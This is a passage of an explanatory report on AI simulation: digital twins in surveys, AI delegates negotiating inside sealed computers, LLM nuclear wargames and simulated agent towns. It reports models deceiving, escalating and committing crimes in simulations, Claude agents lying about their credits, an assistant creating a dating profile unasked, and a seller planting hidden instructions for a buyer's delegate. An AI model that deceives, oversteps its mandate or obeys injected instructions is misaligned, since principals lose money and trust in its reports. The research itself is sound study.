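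Few of the critics' objections apply to this modest claim. The disagreement is about prediction, where the evidence since 2025 is mixed. The defenders have been largely right so far about variety and bias. Using interviews and surveys together closed about half of the gap between sketches and real people on most of the distortions the Stanford team measured. Training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions closed more than two thirds of it.

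The evidence currently favors the critics on unfamiliar situations. The Columbia twins and the Pew twins both had plenty of information about the people they represented, but did badly on new questions. A principal doesn't have to wait for the dispute to end, because comparing a simulation with a human sample can show whether it works for one particular question. The result applies only to that question, so a supplier's past successes on other questions can't replace a new comparison.

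### What Simile and Aaru sell

Investors have been less cautious than the researchers. Simile, a company whose founders include several researchers from the Stanford study, raised $100 million in February 2026. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that it raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (Observer, 2026) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS uses Simile for simulated focus groups and the polling company Gallup uses it to build digital panels.

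Simile's chief executive, Joon Park, has said that the company can predict about 80% of the questions analysts ask when a business presents its quarterly results. To judge that figure, readers would need to compare it with a simple guess, like the most common answer in the Stanford study. Analysts ask about many of the same things every quarter, so a list of last quarter's questions might also score well.

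Aaru, a New York company, works from public and licensed data instead of interviews. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), from a Chinese business site, puts its valuation at close to $1 billion and names McDonald's and the accounting firm EY among its clients. Aaru reportedly repeated a complicated EY survey in one day with very similar results. It got its forecast of the 2024 US election wrong. These results prove little about the method, because each is a single case, the election was close, and the survey had already been carried out.

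Aaru's figures have also reached readers who didn't know they were simulated. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. This may well be true, but the finding came from an Aaru simulation rather than from asking patients, and Axios did not at first mention this (Key, 2026, *It's kind of like magic*). Axios later added an editor's note (The Straits Times, *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*).

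The largest project is MatrAIx, in which more than 200 researchers, led from Harvard and MIT, have created 8.3 billion AI personas, roughly one for every person alive. Even this many personas add little to a survey if their answers match real people's only weakly. If the correlation were 0.2, adding all 8.3 billion to a survey of 400 people would help as much as surveying 17 more people.

### Consent to being copied

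Once a person's twin exists, its owner can question it for years about her health, her marriage or her vote, without her knowing the questions or the answers. She can't skip a question or hang up, as she could in a survey. Agreeing to a twin is therefore a bigger step than agreeing to a two-hour interview, and a consent form should treat the two separately.

Companies differ in how much choice they give people over the use of their data. Observer reports that Simile's models use data from hundreds of thousands of people who signed up for its studies. That is a better basis than public and licensed data, which may come from people who have never heard of the company using it. But signing up for a study doesn't determine which clients may question a person's digital twin, or whether that person can have it deleted.

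The Columbia team published its data so that others could check its results, as critics had wanted the Stanford team to do. The original set of answers, from about 2,000 people, has been downloaded roughly 15,000 times. The researchers withhold participants' recruitment numbers to protect their privacy, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a participant later changes their mind about sharing their answers.

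If an insurer or an employer consulted a person's twin, a wrong answer could hurt her as much as a true one, and she would have no chance to correct it. The twins measured so far are not accurate enough to justify using one to decide anything about the person it copies. A principal who needs only a total or an average can avoid most of these problems by using group personas, like the 50 that stood for H&M's customers, or by deleting the individual answers after combining them.

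## Letting delegates negotiate and report back

A digital twin that answers a survey doesn't commit its owner to anything, but a delegate can make mistakes that cost the party it represents money. Two companies might still have delegates negotiate in a sandbox and read only the result, because the talks could reveal something valuable.

### Why an inventor keeps quiet

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, because nobody can value an idea they haven't seen. But a buyer who has seen it can use it without paying. Patents and non-disclosure agreements offer some protection, although the inventor has to discover the misuse and then prove it in court.

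*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this problem as a game. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with a buyer's investment, and the inventor could make $400,000 without help. She first decides how much to reveal, and the buyer then either pays or uses what it has seen for free. The inventor knows that using it for free is always more profitable for the buyer, so she reveals nothing and earns $400,000 alone. The buyer earns nothing, and the other $600,000 is never created.

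Their solution is a sealed computer. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. With AI delegates inside it, the game has five steps:

1. The inventor learns what her invention is worth. The buyer doesn't know.
2. Both sides decide whether to send a delegate. If either refuses, they are back in the original situation.
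3. The buyer sets the most its delegate may pay, and the inventor gives her delegate the invention.
4. Inside the sealed computer, the inventor's delegate reveals the invention and the two delegates bargain over the price.
5. If both accept, the computer releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either walks away, it deletes everything.

The delegates divide the value by a standard formula called the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If V is the value revealed and α is the share the inventor could earn alone, the price P maximises

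(P − αV) · (V − P)

which gives P = V(1 + α)/2. With V at $1 million and α at 0.4, the price is $700,000, and each side is $300,000 better off than without a deal. The inventor also has no reason to hold anything back. Each dollar of value that her delegate reveals earns her 70 cents, and each dollar she keeps to herself earns 40.

All this assumes that the delegates can tell what an invention is worth by inspecting it, which human experts often can't. The seller could instead use cryptography to prove selected facts about the invention without revealing it, but those facts may not show that it is what the buyer wants. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift pays for a product and receives an elephant, because the seller proved only that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol.

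### Leaks and mistakes

Attackers sometimes break into sealed computers. If the inventor trusts the computer only with secrets worth up to $600,000, she can reveal that much of the invention and withhold the rest. She then earns 0.7 × $600,000 + 0.4 × $400,000 = $580,000, which is still much more than $400,000.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest protecting larger secrets by splitting the invention among five cloud companies so that any three could reassemble it. They assume that three companies conspiring to steal it would have a 4.4% chance of getting caught, and that each would then lose a business worth $7.5 billion. On those figures, the companies would lose money on average by stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion.

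They describe their assumptions as somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. For example, they assume that companies acting together are easier to catch than companies acting separately. Without that assumption, the result is about $340 million. The calculation also covers only theft by the cloud companies. It doesn't apply to outside hackers, because they have no $7.5 billion business to lose.

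The delegates can make mistakes too. In the model, the inventor's delegate rejects any offer below the agreed formula. If the buyer's delegate mistakenly offers $650,000 instead of $700,000, the deal collapses, even though both sides would have been better off at that price. If it offers too much, the buyer's budget limit of $800,000 caps the overpayment at $100,000, and even then the buyer gains $200,000.

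Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement tolerates surprisingly large errors. Both sides do still do better on average than with no deal, but that is a low standard because the buyer gets nothing without one. When errors are as likely to be low as high, half of all deals fail. The model also treats errors as random, but a seller could push every error in the same direction by hiding instructions to the buyer's delegate in the description of the invention, and the sealed computer would delete the evidence.

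### What the principals learn

Designs differ in how much information the delegates report back. *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes a middle option, in which the delegates talk with full knowledge of both sides but report only limited information to each party.

| Design | After a deal | After no deal | Can anyone review the talks? |
|---|---|---|---|
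| Logged talks | Every message | Every message | Yes |
| Selected information | The terms and some facts | Some facts | Only if the operator keeps a log |
| Sealed computer | The agreement | Nothing except that there was no deal | No |

Some information leaks even in the last row. If a buyer tells its delegate to walk away unless the invention works without lithium, failed talks give the buyer some evidence that the invention needs lithium.

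The drawback of secrecy is that nobody can find out how the delegates reached their agreement. If the inventor receives $500,000, she can't tell whether the buyer's delegate found a real flaw or her own delegate bargained badly.

Anthropic's employee market shows how easily people overlook bad bargaining. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly gave some employees its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic could detect the difference only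 because it had records of the same people trading in parallel runs.

A principal who needs secrecy can at least test the delegate beforehand by sending it into dozens of practice negotiations over made-up inventions, keeping the full transcripts, and checking how often it gives in too early. These tests reveal no secrets, but the real opponent may use a different model or a trick that never came up in the tests.

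### Can a delegate tell a secure room from an insecure one?

The inventor benefits from a sealed computer only if her delegate speaks freely there and stays quiet elsewhere. But a language model runs the same way on any machine and can learn about its surroundings only from the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models responded to different evidence of security.

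Each model acted as an inventor's delegate and answered a buyer's request for technical details. The researchers used ten inventions and four conditions. In the first condition, they told the model in the prompt that the computer was not secure, and in the second, that it was secure. The other two added a tool that checked the computer's attestation, a proof from the hardware that the right program is running. The check passed in one and failed in the other. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs, and had Claude Opus 4.6 score each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

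| Model | Told it is insecure | Told it is secure | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, average disclosure hardly changed, but seven models disclosed more than they did with only an unverified claim in the prompt, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o's fell by 71%.

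None of the runs took place in a sealed computer, and the researchers made up the results of the checks, but this doesn't matter much for measuring how models react to evidence. A bigger weakness is that the test covered a single reply instead of a whole negotiation, so a model that disclosed little may have been bargaining sensibly. Models that disclosed everything may have been careless rather than confident. GPT-5.2 disclosed more than half of the details even when the prompt warned that messages might leak.

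Bottazzi and Park treat models' inability to verify safety as the main open problem. The model receives the result of a check as text, so a dishonest operator could fake a pass. A principal should therefore work around the problem by having its own software check the attestation first and give the delegate the secret only if the check passes. The delegate then needs only a clear instruction about what it may reveal.

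Even then, delegates may not use the secrecy well. Bottazzi and Park also had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. They expected sealed negotiations to produce more alliances, because players could discuss their plans without fear of a leak. Instead, the models sent fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

### Twins that meet before their owners do

Dating has a similar problem because people may not want to tell a stranger much about themselves until they know the stranger is interested. A twin could talk first and report only who seems worth meeting. Hindi (2026), in *Can AI improve your dating life?*, quotes the communication researcher Nicole Ellison, who calls online dating a form of labour and understands why people want to outsource it.

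Pixel Societies, a prototype that three London programmers built at a hackathon in March 2026, sends personalised agents around a virtual campus to look for friends, colleagues or partners for their owners. According to Financiarul's *AI-ul care iti traieste un milion de vieti*, one journalist's agent, based on only a few questionnaire answers and social media links, spoke in clichés, invented a reporting trip to Sweden and kept telling others to skip the pleasantries. A few hundred people have tried the prototype, and they most often ask for romantic matches. TechDefused reports that the developers may charge for simulation credits.

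With a more modest aim, the design company IDEO made an AI twin for every attendee at a 2026 technology conference. In a virtual copy of the venue, 598 twins held 5,554 conversations. Attendees could follow their own twin's conversations only in person at IDEO's booth, but they could take home a printed summary that didn't identify anyone else's twin. IDEO deleted its databases on the last night of the conference.

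IDEO's twins exchanged 52,350 words, or about nine per conversation, which is too few to show much about whether two people would get on. One twin got stuck in the women's bathroom for the whole conference and made more connections than any other, so the number of connections evidently depended on the map as well as on the people. These limitations mattered little for IDEO's purpose of giving strangers something to talk about, but a dating service that ranked people by the same numbers would need far better evidence.

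Research on speed dating gives reasons for doubt. Researchers divide one person's desire for another into three parts: how keen that person is on dates in general, how attractive everyone finds the partner, and what is specific to the pair, which is the part a matchmaker most needs to know. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel in which the pair-specific part was the largest, and nothing people reported about themselves beforehand could predict it.

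People's opinions of a particular partner are more useful. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a project in which 208 single people reported on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. Participants' own traits added little to predictions of romantic interest once the researchers knew what they thought of each partner. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* finds that people's impressions straight after a speed date help predict what happens later. Supporters of twin dating could reply that this is why twins should meet instead of comparing profiles.

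Ye and colleagues tested that idea with recordings of video calls between strangers. They took 355 pairs who had talked, built a twin of each of the 710 people from that person's other calls, let each pair's twins meet, and asked each twin how much it liked its partner. They then compared the twins' answers with what the real people had said after their own call.

| What the prediction used | Correlation with real liking |
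|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Rehearsals by twins | 0.277 |
| The real call, read by the same model | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and past ratings by and of each person | 0.330 |
| Rehearsals, questionnaires and each person's past ratings | 0.378 |

The correlation disappeared when the researchers swapped in another pair's conversation, so the rehearsals did contain information about the particular pair. But the twins did only slightly better than questionnaires, and worse than a simple statistical model that used people's past ratings. When one person had liked the other more, the twins identified which one in only 53% to 54% of cases. Making the twins sound more like their owners didn't help.

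Liking someone after a video call is also different from wanting to date them. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) simulated speed dates that had really taken place and measured how often their method ranked a pair that had matched above one that hadn't. The method did so 60% of the time, compared with 61% for a conventional statistical model and 50% for guessing.

Rehearsed negotiations may be even worse. Ye and colleagues also ran a pilot with 1,030 pairs of people who had bargained over camping supplies, and tried to predict how much each pair liked each other afterwards. A model given the real negotiations reached a correlation of 0.523. With negotiations between twins, the correlation was 0.159, lower than the 0.227 of a simple model using only information from before the talks. The pilot measured liking, not the terms of the deal, but the result is a reason not to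 assume that real people will bargain the way their delegates do.

Ye and colleagues recommend treating the twins' suggestions as hints, which people confirm by meeting. A bad suggestion then wastes about an hour. Missed matches are harder to notice, because two people who would have liked each other are never introduced if their twins' simulated conversation goes badly. A service could estimate how often this happens by including a few random suggestions and comparing the results.

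### Where a rehearsal becomes a commitment

Growers and shops negotiate many sales by phone while the produce spoils, so four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built agents to negotiate for them on a platform for selling fresh food. As MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes, a program first checks whether the two sides' requirements for price, quantity, timing, location and quality overlap. If they do, it opens a negotiation, and the agents exchange offers until they agree or walk away.

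A second program, the Orchestrator, compares each agreement with the other negotiations in progress. Suppose a grower can sell a load of strawberries for $1,000 now, or wait for an 80% chance of $1,300 from another shop. Waiting has an expected value of $1,040, so the Orchestrator may put the first deal on hold. If the real chance is only 70%, waiting is worth $910 and delaying the deal is the wrong decision.

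In 182,812 simulations, the agents reached agreement more than 90% of the time, and the Orchestrator approved 56% of the completed agreements. MIT IDE compares the agents' 5% walk-away rate favourably with that of human negotiators. The comparison seems unfair, because the program opens a negotiation only when a deal is possible. Real buyers may also walk away more often than simulated ones, which would make the Orchestrator too likely to wait.

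The 56% are only recommendations. On the live platform, a human supervisor will read the terms, the negotiation history and the Orchestrator's reasons, then approve, change or reject the deal. Until then, the grower can reset everything without losing anything. The strawberries are sold once the supervisor approves the deal and the other side can rely on it. MIT IDE reports that the whole process takes 22 seconds, which can't include much time for a person to read. The platform has not yet had a pilot with live suppliers and buyers.

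### Approving a deal or letting it happen

The supervisor's approval is a form of ratification, in which a delegate's agreement binds nobody until the principal accepts it. With automatic execution, the agreement takes effect as soon as the delegates reach it, as it did in Anthropic's market and would in the sealed computer.

Ratification works well against mistakes that the principal can recognise at a glance. One Anthropic employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, because it knew only what he had said in an interview of less than ten minutes. He would probably have rejected the purchase if asked. Ratification is much less useful against a poor price, since the employees who thought Haiku's deals were fair would presumably have approved them. A principal needs something to compare the terms with, such as recent prices or the results of other runs.

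It also works poorly for the inventor's problem, because a buyer that can inspect the invention before approving the deal can reject the deal and keep the idea. To prevent this, the buyer has to either approve the price without seeing what it is paying for, or set its conditions in advance and let the computer complete the sale automatically.

Ratification can leave the other party waiting as well. A grower can't sell strawberries elsewhere while a shop decides whether to approve the deal, so each approval needs a deadline. If a supervisor changes the price, the other party has to agree again.

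Automatic execution is reasonable when the principal has set a small limit beforehand on what the delegate can lose. Anthropic gave each agent $100 to spend, but still said that people should not deploy agents this way in the real world. The principal should also limit the kinds of action a delegate may take. The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting* reports that Jack Luo, a student in California, told his AI assistant to explore several platforms for AI agents. Without being asked, it created a dating profile for him and began screening potential partners. He was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

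## Repeating and varying the runs: lessons from wargames

Two delegates that negotiate over the same bicycle twice may agree on different prices. One run can show that a result is possible, which is sometimes all a principal needs, but it is poor evidence of how likely that result is. Repeating the run gives a better estimate of that likelihood, but it doesn't correct an error built into the simulation.

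Wargames illustrate both points well, because several researchers have recently replaced the human players with language models and obtained conflicting results.

### What more runs can fix

Bias is the gap between the truth and the average that a simulation would reach after endless runs. Spread is the typical distance between a single run and that average, which statisticians call the standard deviation. For the average of n independent runs, the expected error follows this formula:

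squared error = bias² + spread² / n

Suppose the clothes shop wants to know what percentage of its regular customers would pay $18 for trousers. Its simulation overstates the figure by 8 points on average, and single runs have a spread of 10 points. The typical error is √(64 + 100) = 12.8 points after one run, √(64 + 4) = 8.2 after 25 runs and 8.0 after 2,500. Repeating the simulation cannot bring the typical error below 8 points, and 25 runs already come close to that limit.

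The other 2,475 runs can even do harm by making the result look more trustworthy than it is. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 4 points to 0.4, but the estimate is still 8 points too high. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Detecting this kind of bias takes evidence from outside the model, such as the human samples researchers use to correct simulated surveys.

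Repetition is still needed to measure the spread and find rare events. If a disaster never happens in 20 runs, its chance of happening in each run could still be as high as 14%. After 300 runs without one, the upper limit is about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

Varying the set-up can reduce errors that remain however often the same set-up is repeated. Suppose that the choice of wording typically moves the shop's result up or down by 6 points. If the shop uses the same wording for all 2,500 runs, every run contains the same shift. If it uses five wordings for 500 runs each, the shifts partly cancel out, which reduces the typical error from wording to about 2.7 points without any extra runs. The shop also learns how much the wording affects the result.

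### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

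Each turn, an agent assessed the crisis and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose its actual action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously.

The agents chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear strikes on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw only a description of each action, not the score between −95 and 1,000 that the software gave it. The software moved territory towards the side with the higher score, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately.

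Payne also included accidents. When an agent chose an action at the nuclear end of the scale, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

Separating signals from actions let Payne measure deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At higher levels it usually went further than it had signaled, and its opponents never adjusted.

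In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. No agent ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

### How much 21 games can show

Even if the 21 games were independent draws, which is a generous assumption, 20 out of 21 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99.9% for this simulation's true rate.

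The games were not independent, because the same three models played all of them, with the same two countries and the same rules. If one model tends to escalate, that can affect all 13 games it plays. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty about other models or crises, and more games between the same three models would not fix this.

The category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes every action from a tactical strike upwards. Two of those actions are threats to attack cities, which an agent can make without having used any weapon. Counting threats and strikes separately would avoid the ambiguity.

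The rules may have encouraged escalation too. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that conceded could only lose it. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the agents were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required decisive nuclear action. An agent that follows such instructions isn't necessarily warlike by disposition.

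Accidents caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the software turned them into an attack on cities. Both games then ended at once, as a critic on the forum LessWrong points out in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, so nobody could see how the agents would have handled the mistake. Payne reports the accidents, but a reader who sees only the total of three wars would wrongly conclude that the models chose all three. A log should always record both the action an agent selected and the one the environment carried out.

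### Did deadlines change the winners?

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The models' records, leaving out the games they played against themselves, were very different:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Timed games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
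| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude's was about 850 in both kinds of game. Opponents that had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 were unprepared when it escalated near the deadline.

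The sample is small, but chance does not explain the pattern very convincingly. If Claude's eight wins had been spread at random over its twelve games, the chance that they included all six open-ended games would be only about 3%. By the same calculation, the chance that GPT-5.2's six wins would all come in timed games is also about 3%. These two results are not independent, because some of Claude's losses were GPT-5.2's wins.

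It is harder to tell whether the deadlines were responsible. The open-ended games were about reassuring allies or about a rising power challenging an established one. The timed games involved scarce minerals, a threatened coup, fear of a first strike and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that the timed games also had different stories, but considers the deadlines the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. In its reasoning on the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that there would be no later turn in which to recover, which fits this view.

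The operator could easily test the deadline's effect by playing the minerals scenario 50 times with its 15-turn limit and 50 times without, changing nothing else. If GPT-5.2 escalated only in the timed version, the deadline would be the cause, at least in that scenario. Such an effect would matter outside wargames, because a company might test an assistant without time pressure and then deploy it where every task has a deadline.

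### States, leaders or models

The tournament shows how three language models played a particular game, but it's much less clear what it shows about governments. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide data on models, not on the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement, including the players' arguments with each other and the discussion afterwards.

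The researchers suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy say much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

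Payne regards AI simulation as a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. He doesn't claim that models are accurate copies of leaders. Calibrated models could play thousands of games to test alliances or deterrence arrangements. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he also argues for studying models because they are beginning to advise human strategists. A principal who takes such advice needs to know how the model itself behaves.

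Calibration will be difficult for nuclear crises, since there is no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war against each other. Older conflicts have records, but models may have memorized them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. A simulation like this would look accurate if it were tested only from the historical starting position.

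League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a different explanation for escalation. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the agents set their own goals and describe their own moves. The agents carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, the agents again found ways out of the crisis. But when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the agents used nuclear weapons.

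The two projects cover three of the four possible combinations of goals and moves:

| | Agents describe their own moves | Agents choose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set their own goals | League and Dawson: no nuclear attacks | Neither project tried this |
| The game supplies a goal | League and Dawson: nuclear attacks | Payne: tactical level reached in 20 of 21 games |

This pattern suggests that the goal matters more than the list. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their scenario also differed from Payne's. They propose testing all four combinations of goal and list with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. If supplying a goal causes most of the escalation, the results of earlier studies reflect the design of the games more than the models' dispositions.

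### Comparisons with human experts

Two studies from 2024 popularized the idea that models are warlike. According to Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models also reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are long out of date, but comparing models with human players is still a good way to look for bias.

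A game in November 2025 drew the opposite complaint. George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchoring in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor.

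The NATO players found this pressure realistic, and it divided them over whether to stay firm or hold back. But the outside experts on Russia thought the model, which never made a nuclear threat, was too logical and measured, with none of the sudden risks or displays of strength they associated with the Kremlin.

The instructions probably explain part of this restraint. The model had to weigh its options using a score that penalised escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Payne's rules instead rewarded escalation with territory, and the models in his games escalated more, as one would expect. But the games also differed in their models, scenarios and opponents.

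Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader's personality, including triggers such as humiliation that could provoke an extreme response. This could make the adversary more lifelike, but the designer would then choose how often it acts rashly. The designer should therefore run the game with the trigger at several strengths, and without it. If NATO's best response depends on how strong the trigger is, the planners need better evidence about the real leader before they rely on the game.

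A single game was enough to give the NATO players dilemmas to think about, and they could judge for themselves whether those dilemmas were plausible. It also exposed factual mistakes. The model offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it based a "safety zone" around the platform on a treaty that doesn't provide for such zones. But one game can't show how likely Russia would be to send armed ships.

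The US military is investing in both kinds of game. WarMatrix is a system for wargames with human players. It uses AI to speed up the analysis, and it uses physics-based models to help work out the results of each move. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports its first use, in a two-week game with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. The players completed just over six moves, each representing 24 hours. A game that size is too expensive to repeat often, but the software records the decisions and can repeat its rulings, so analysts should be able to test whether different assumptions would have changed the outcome.

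Ender's Foundry, one of the Department of War's seven priority AI projects, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the exchange of lessons between the people who build simulations and those who use them. Faster simulation makes it practical to repeat a game thousands of times, so checks for bias become more important.

### Five worlds with different inhabitants

Wargames last hours or days, but some simulations follow agents for much longer. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in it for 15 days. The agents could work, write, form relationships and pass laws by a 70% vote. They had to maintain their energy to survive, and the rules prohibited violence, theft and arson. The researchers made five versions of the town, which differed only in the models behind the agents.

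| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Violence, theft and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose rapidly, then levelled off | 12 |

Each row describes one run. The ten agents in a town influence one another, so they don't count as ten independent tests. For example, one early arson attack could start a feud that involves everybody. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found that the broad outcome stayed the same but the exact numbers changed. They make no statistical claim about which model is better.

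The largest differences are still informative. Under identical rules, everybody survived in one town and everybody died in another, and the repeated runs make a fluke unlikely. So a council that tested a new by-law on a simulated town might learn more about its choice of model than about the by-law. The runs don't show that Grok agents always die out, because an outcome that occurs in three runs out of three could have a true rate as low as about 30%.

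The smaller differences are weak evidence. Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adapt to the norms of their neighbours, partly because Claude agents broke the rules in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed town and never in their own. But one agent committed all three of the offences behind that figure. The evidence from the Grok agents is stronger, since their rate fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents. Running several more mixed towns, with the models assigned to different roles each time, would be a much better test.

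How the towns rank also depends on the measure. The Claude town was the best of the five on crime but the worst on honesty, because its agents repeatedly begged for credits by claiming to have none when the records showed otherwise. A language model used for automatic scoring flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but only 12 were correct when checked against the records. Some of the false alarms were true reports of real crimes.

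Emergence World can also give agents live news, weather and internet access. An operator comparing set-ups can switch these off and add outside events later as another variable.

### A test plan

Suppose the clothes shop worries that a rival will keep its trousers at $16 if the shop raises its own price to $18. It builds an agent to play the rival and see how often the rival follows the increase. The plan below tests whether the answer depends on choices that have nothing to do with the real rival.

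| What to vary | Versions for the shop | Why the wargames suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three, from different companies | Identical rules produced very different towns |
| Wording | No goal, maximise profit, or gain customers | Agents used nuclear weapons after Red received an objective |
| Deadline | Season ends in four weeks, or no end date | GPT-5.2 escalated much further in timed games |
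| Starting state | Rival has normal stock, or far too much | An agent may only be repeating familiar history |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. With ten runs of each, the shop needs 360 runs. The simulated sales encounters in *What Makes a Sale?* cost up to $0.20 each. At that price, 360 runs would cost $72, though long negotiations would cost more.

Testing every combination lets the shop use all 360 runs to measure the effects of the deadline, the model, the wording and the starting state. To measure the deadline's effect, the shop compares the 180 runs with a deadline to the 180 without one, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Changing one factor at a time would need more runs for the same precision and could miss cases where two factors interact.

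In Payne's games, deadlines coincided with a very large increase in GPT-5.2's escalation and hardly any in Claude's, so an average across the two would not describe either model. The shop should therefore also compare timed and untimed runs separately for each model. With 60 runs on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, small enough to detect a reversal but too large to detect a subtle effect.

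Before the first run, the shop should write down its main measure and define it exactly. For example, "the rival follows" could mean that the rival charges at least $17.50 within two weeks. The shop should also decide how to treat runs that stall and what result would change its decision. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever measure looks most interesting after the runs. Emergence World has eleven indicators. If eleven measures were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43%.

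A few trial runs can reveal faults and show roughly how much the results vary, but the shop should leave them out of the final results. It should also use a fixed version of each model, because a supplier's update halfway through could look like an effect of whatever the shop was testing. If the environment contains random accidents or a game master played by a model, the shop should repeat some of the planned runs without the accidents or with a different game master.

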